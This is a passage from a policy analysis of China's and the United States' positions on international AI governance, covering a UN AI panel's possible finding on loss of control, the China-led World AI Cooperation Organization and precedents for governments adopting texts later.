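But accepting the panel's sentence would be harder for China than repeating that people should stay in control. Foreign officials could ask why China allows companies to release increasingly capable open models, which developers cannot recall once released, if it agrees that nobody can reliably control the most autonomous models. Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in the same speech in which he warned of loss of control. Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the most general models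 and concentrates on the safety of applications.

China could therefore look for a milder sentence, or one that applies only to future systems. Other governments could still quote that sentence back to Beijing. Few people inside China could press the leadership on it, so most of the pressure would have to come from foreign governments that buy Chinese technology or negotiate with Beijing. China resisted a faster timetable at the IPCC, and some delegates said this was partly because it feared that findings would increase pressure on it. It might be just as wary of an AI finding with consequences for its own industry.

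### Using the American absence as an excuse

American refusals could also help officials in Beijing who want less regulation. They could argue that China would fall behind if it restrained its developers while Trump left American companies alone. In September, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summed up the White House meeting as Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs, a contrast these officials could cite in support.

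As far as is known, Chinese leaders have not made this argument publicly, and Xi's language on AI risk became more explicit after the American vote. China also has its own reasons to regulate, including the Communist Party's interest in political stability. Schaefer expects stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release, whatever Washington does.

The US absence would be most useful to China as an excuse for not making international commitments. China could tighten its domestic rules, which it can loosen at any time, while saying that it will accept outside checks on its models only when the United States does. A government worried about losing a race could reasonably take that position, but it would also suit a government that never wanted the checks, and other countries would find it hard to tell which motive China had.

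### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to Geopolitechs (2025). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a step to "practice multilateralism" and a response to developing countries' calls to close the gap in AI.

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

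By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify the agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Accounts of WAICO's early support differ. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that it had no Western members, few African ones and few high-level signatories, and called it "more of an optics exercise". DW counted 12 Asian and ten African countries among the original 29 signatories. African countries therefore made up about a third of the total, so the participants seem to have understated African membership. Their criticism about optics is fairer, since the founders have yet to show what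 the organisation will do.

WAICO has no known plan to assess science. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the agreement does not mention a scientific panel or a regular report either. WAICO overlaps more with the Global Dialogue than with the UN AI panel.

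| | UN AI panel | Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 40 experts in a personal capacity | All UN member states | 38 founding governments |
| Main work | Yearly review of research | Discussion of AI governance | Standards, open source and capacity-building |
| Role in assessment | Writes the findings | Receives them | None known |
| China | Voted to appoint the members | Takes part as a UN member | Host, and first to ratify |
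| United States | Voted against | Sent a working-level speaker | Not a founding member |

WAICO could compete with the UN for money and officials' time, particularly if its members find Chinese training and equipment more useful than reports. But governments do not seem to think they must choose between these bodies. Georgia joined the European Union's statement welcoming the UN AI panel in February and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Kazakhstan signed the same agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica.

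A separate Chinese project comes closer to producing evidence. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for testing AI models. Foreign laboratories that took part might learn how Chinese researchers measure dangerous behaviour, but they would not necessarily get access to unreleased models.

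WAICO's members could add a scientific body later. They are governments, so they could approve its summaries line by line, which the UN AI panel's rules do not allow. An agreed sentence on loss of control would then be some evidence of what China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia think. But without the United States or any other Western country, their approval would do little to persuade officials in Washington and might make the sentence look like one side's position.

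### What a text without the United States can achieve

China cannot get an approved finding from the UN AI panel under its current rules. To change that, it would have to reopen the panel's terms in the review that may begin in September 2027. The Group of 77 has enough members to win a General Assembly vote if they vote together. They did not all do so in February, when Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members and Tunisia abstained.

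Winning such a vote could also defeat its purpose. If the panel answered to diplomats, some of the European governments that insisted on its independence might stop supporting it, and its scientists might leave.

If governments created an approval session on the IPCC's model, American allies could block any sentence. Many might accept that control methods are inadequate, since they have supported both the panel and the Safety Report. They would be more careful about wording that seemed to single out American companies. Washington can also pressure them. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica were seeking reassurance that they would keep access to the most advanced American models after the US government delayed the release of one.

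Scientists may find it easier than governments to overcome national differences. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, told the General Assembly in June that the panel's members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues, according to UN Transcripts. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is encouraging for the quality of the panel's reports, but it does not mean that governments agree.

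If China alone accepted the assessment, the two governments would still lack common knowledge of each other's views. American officials would have some reason to expect Chinese restraint, but Chinese officials would learn nothing new about American intentions and might still press ahead.

A one-sided statement could still be a useful opening offer, because it would give the American side of the SI Dialogue a specific sentence to accept, amend or refuse. China would learn more even from a refusal than from the present silence.

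### Whether the United States could adopt a text later

Governments have sometimes accepted texts that they first rejected or had no part in writing. The nearest scientific example is the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which the first Trump administration refused to "welcome". In 2021, the Biden administration joined other governments in the Glasgow Climate Pact, which included the report's figure for how far global carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by 2030. But American delegates had attended the session where governments approved the report's summary, which they would not have done for an AI text negotiated without them.

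China moved more quickly in one case. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which China does not belong to, adopted principles for trustworthy AI. The following month the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. China could accept them as part of a G20 text without deferring to an organisation it had not joined. But these were general principles, which are harder for a government to dispute than a finding about its companies' products.

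Adoption can take much longer when a text restricts what powerful countries can do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and China did not join until 1992. After a delay that long, the evidence in an AI assessment would be far out of date.

The most relevant American case concerns AI. France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. A draft of the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* stated that participating countries were expected to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. The first Trump administration did not join until May 2020, after the proposal had become the Global Partnership on AI. Michael Kratsios, then US chief technology officer, presented membership partly as a way to counter China. The same president and one of the same officials have therefore already reversed their position on an international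 AI body, but only after its founders had changed the plan, and with competition against China as one of the stated reasons.

That motive would make American officials less willing to adopt a text that China had sponsored, though they could accept Chinese participation, as they did when both countries signed the Delhi Declaration. The United States would be more likely to accept the text later if China let another government propose it and made sure that several American allies were among the first to agree.

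A short sentence would also be easier to adopt than a full assessment. The claim that reliable control methods are lacking might still be true in 2029, even if all the models studied as evidence for it were no longer in use. A new US administration could accept the claim in a joint statement without joining WAICO or recognising the UN AI panel's authority, though its own experts would first need to advise that the claim still held.
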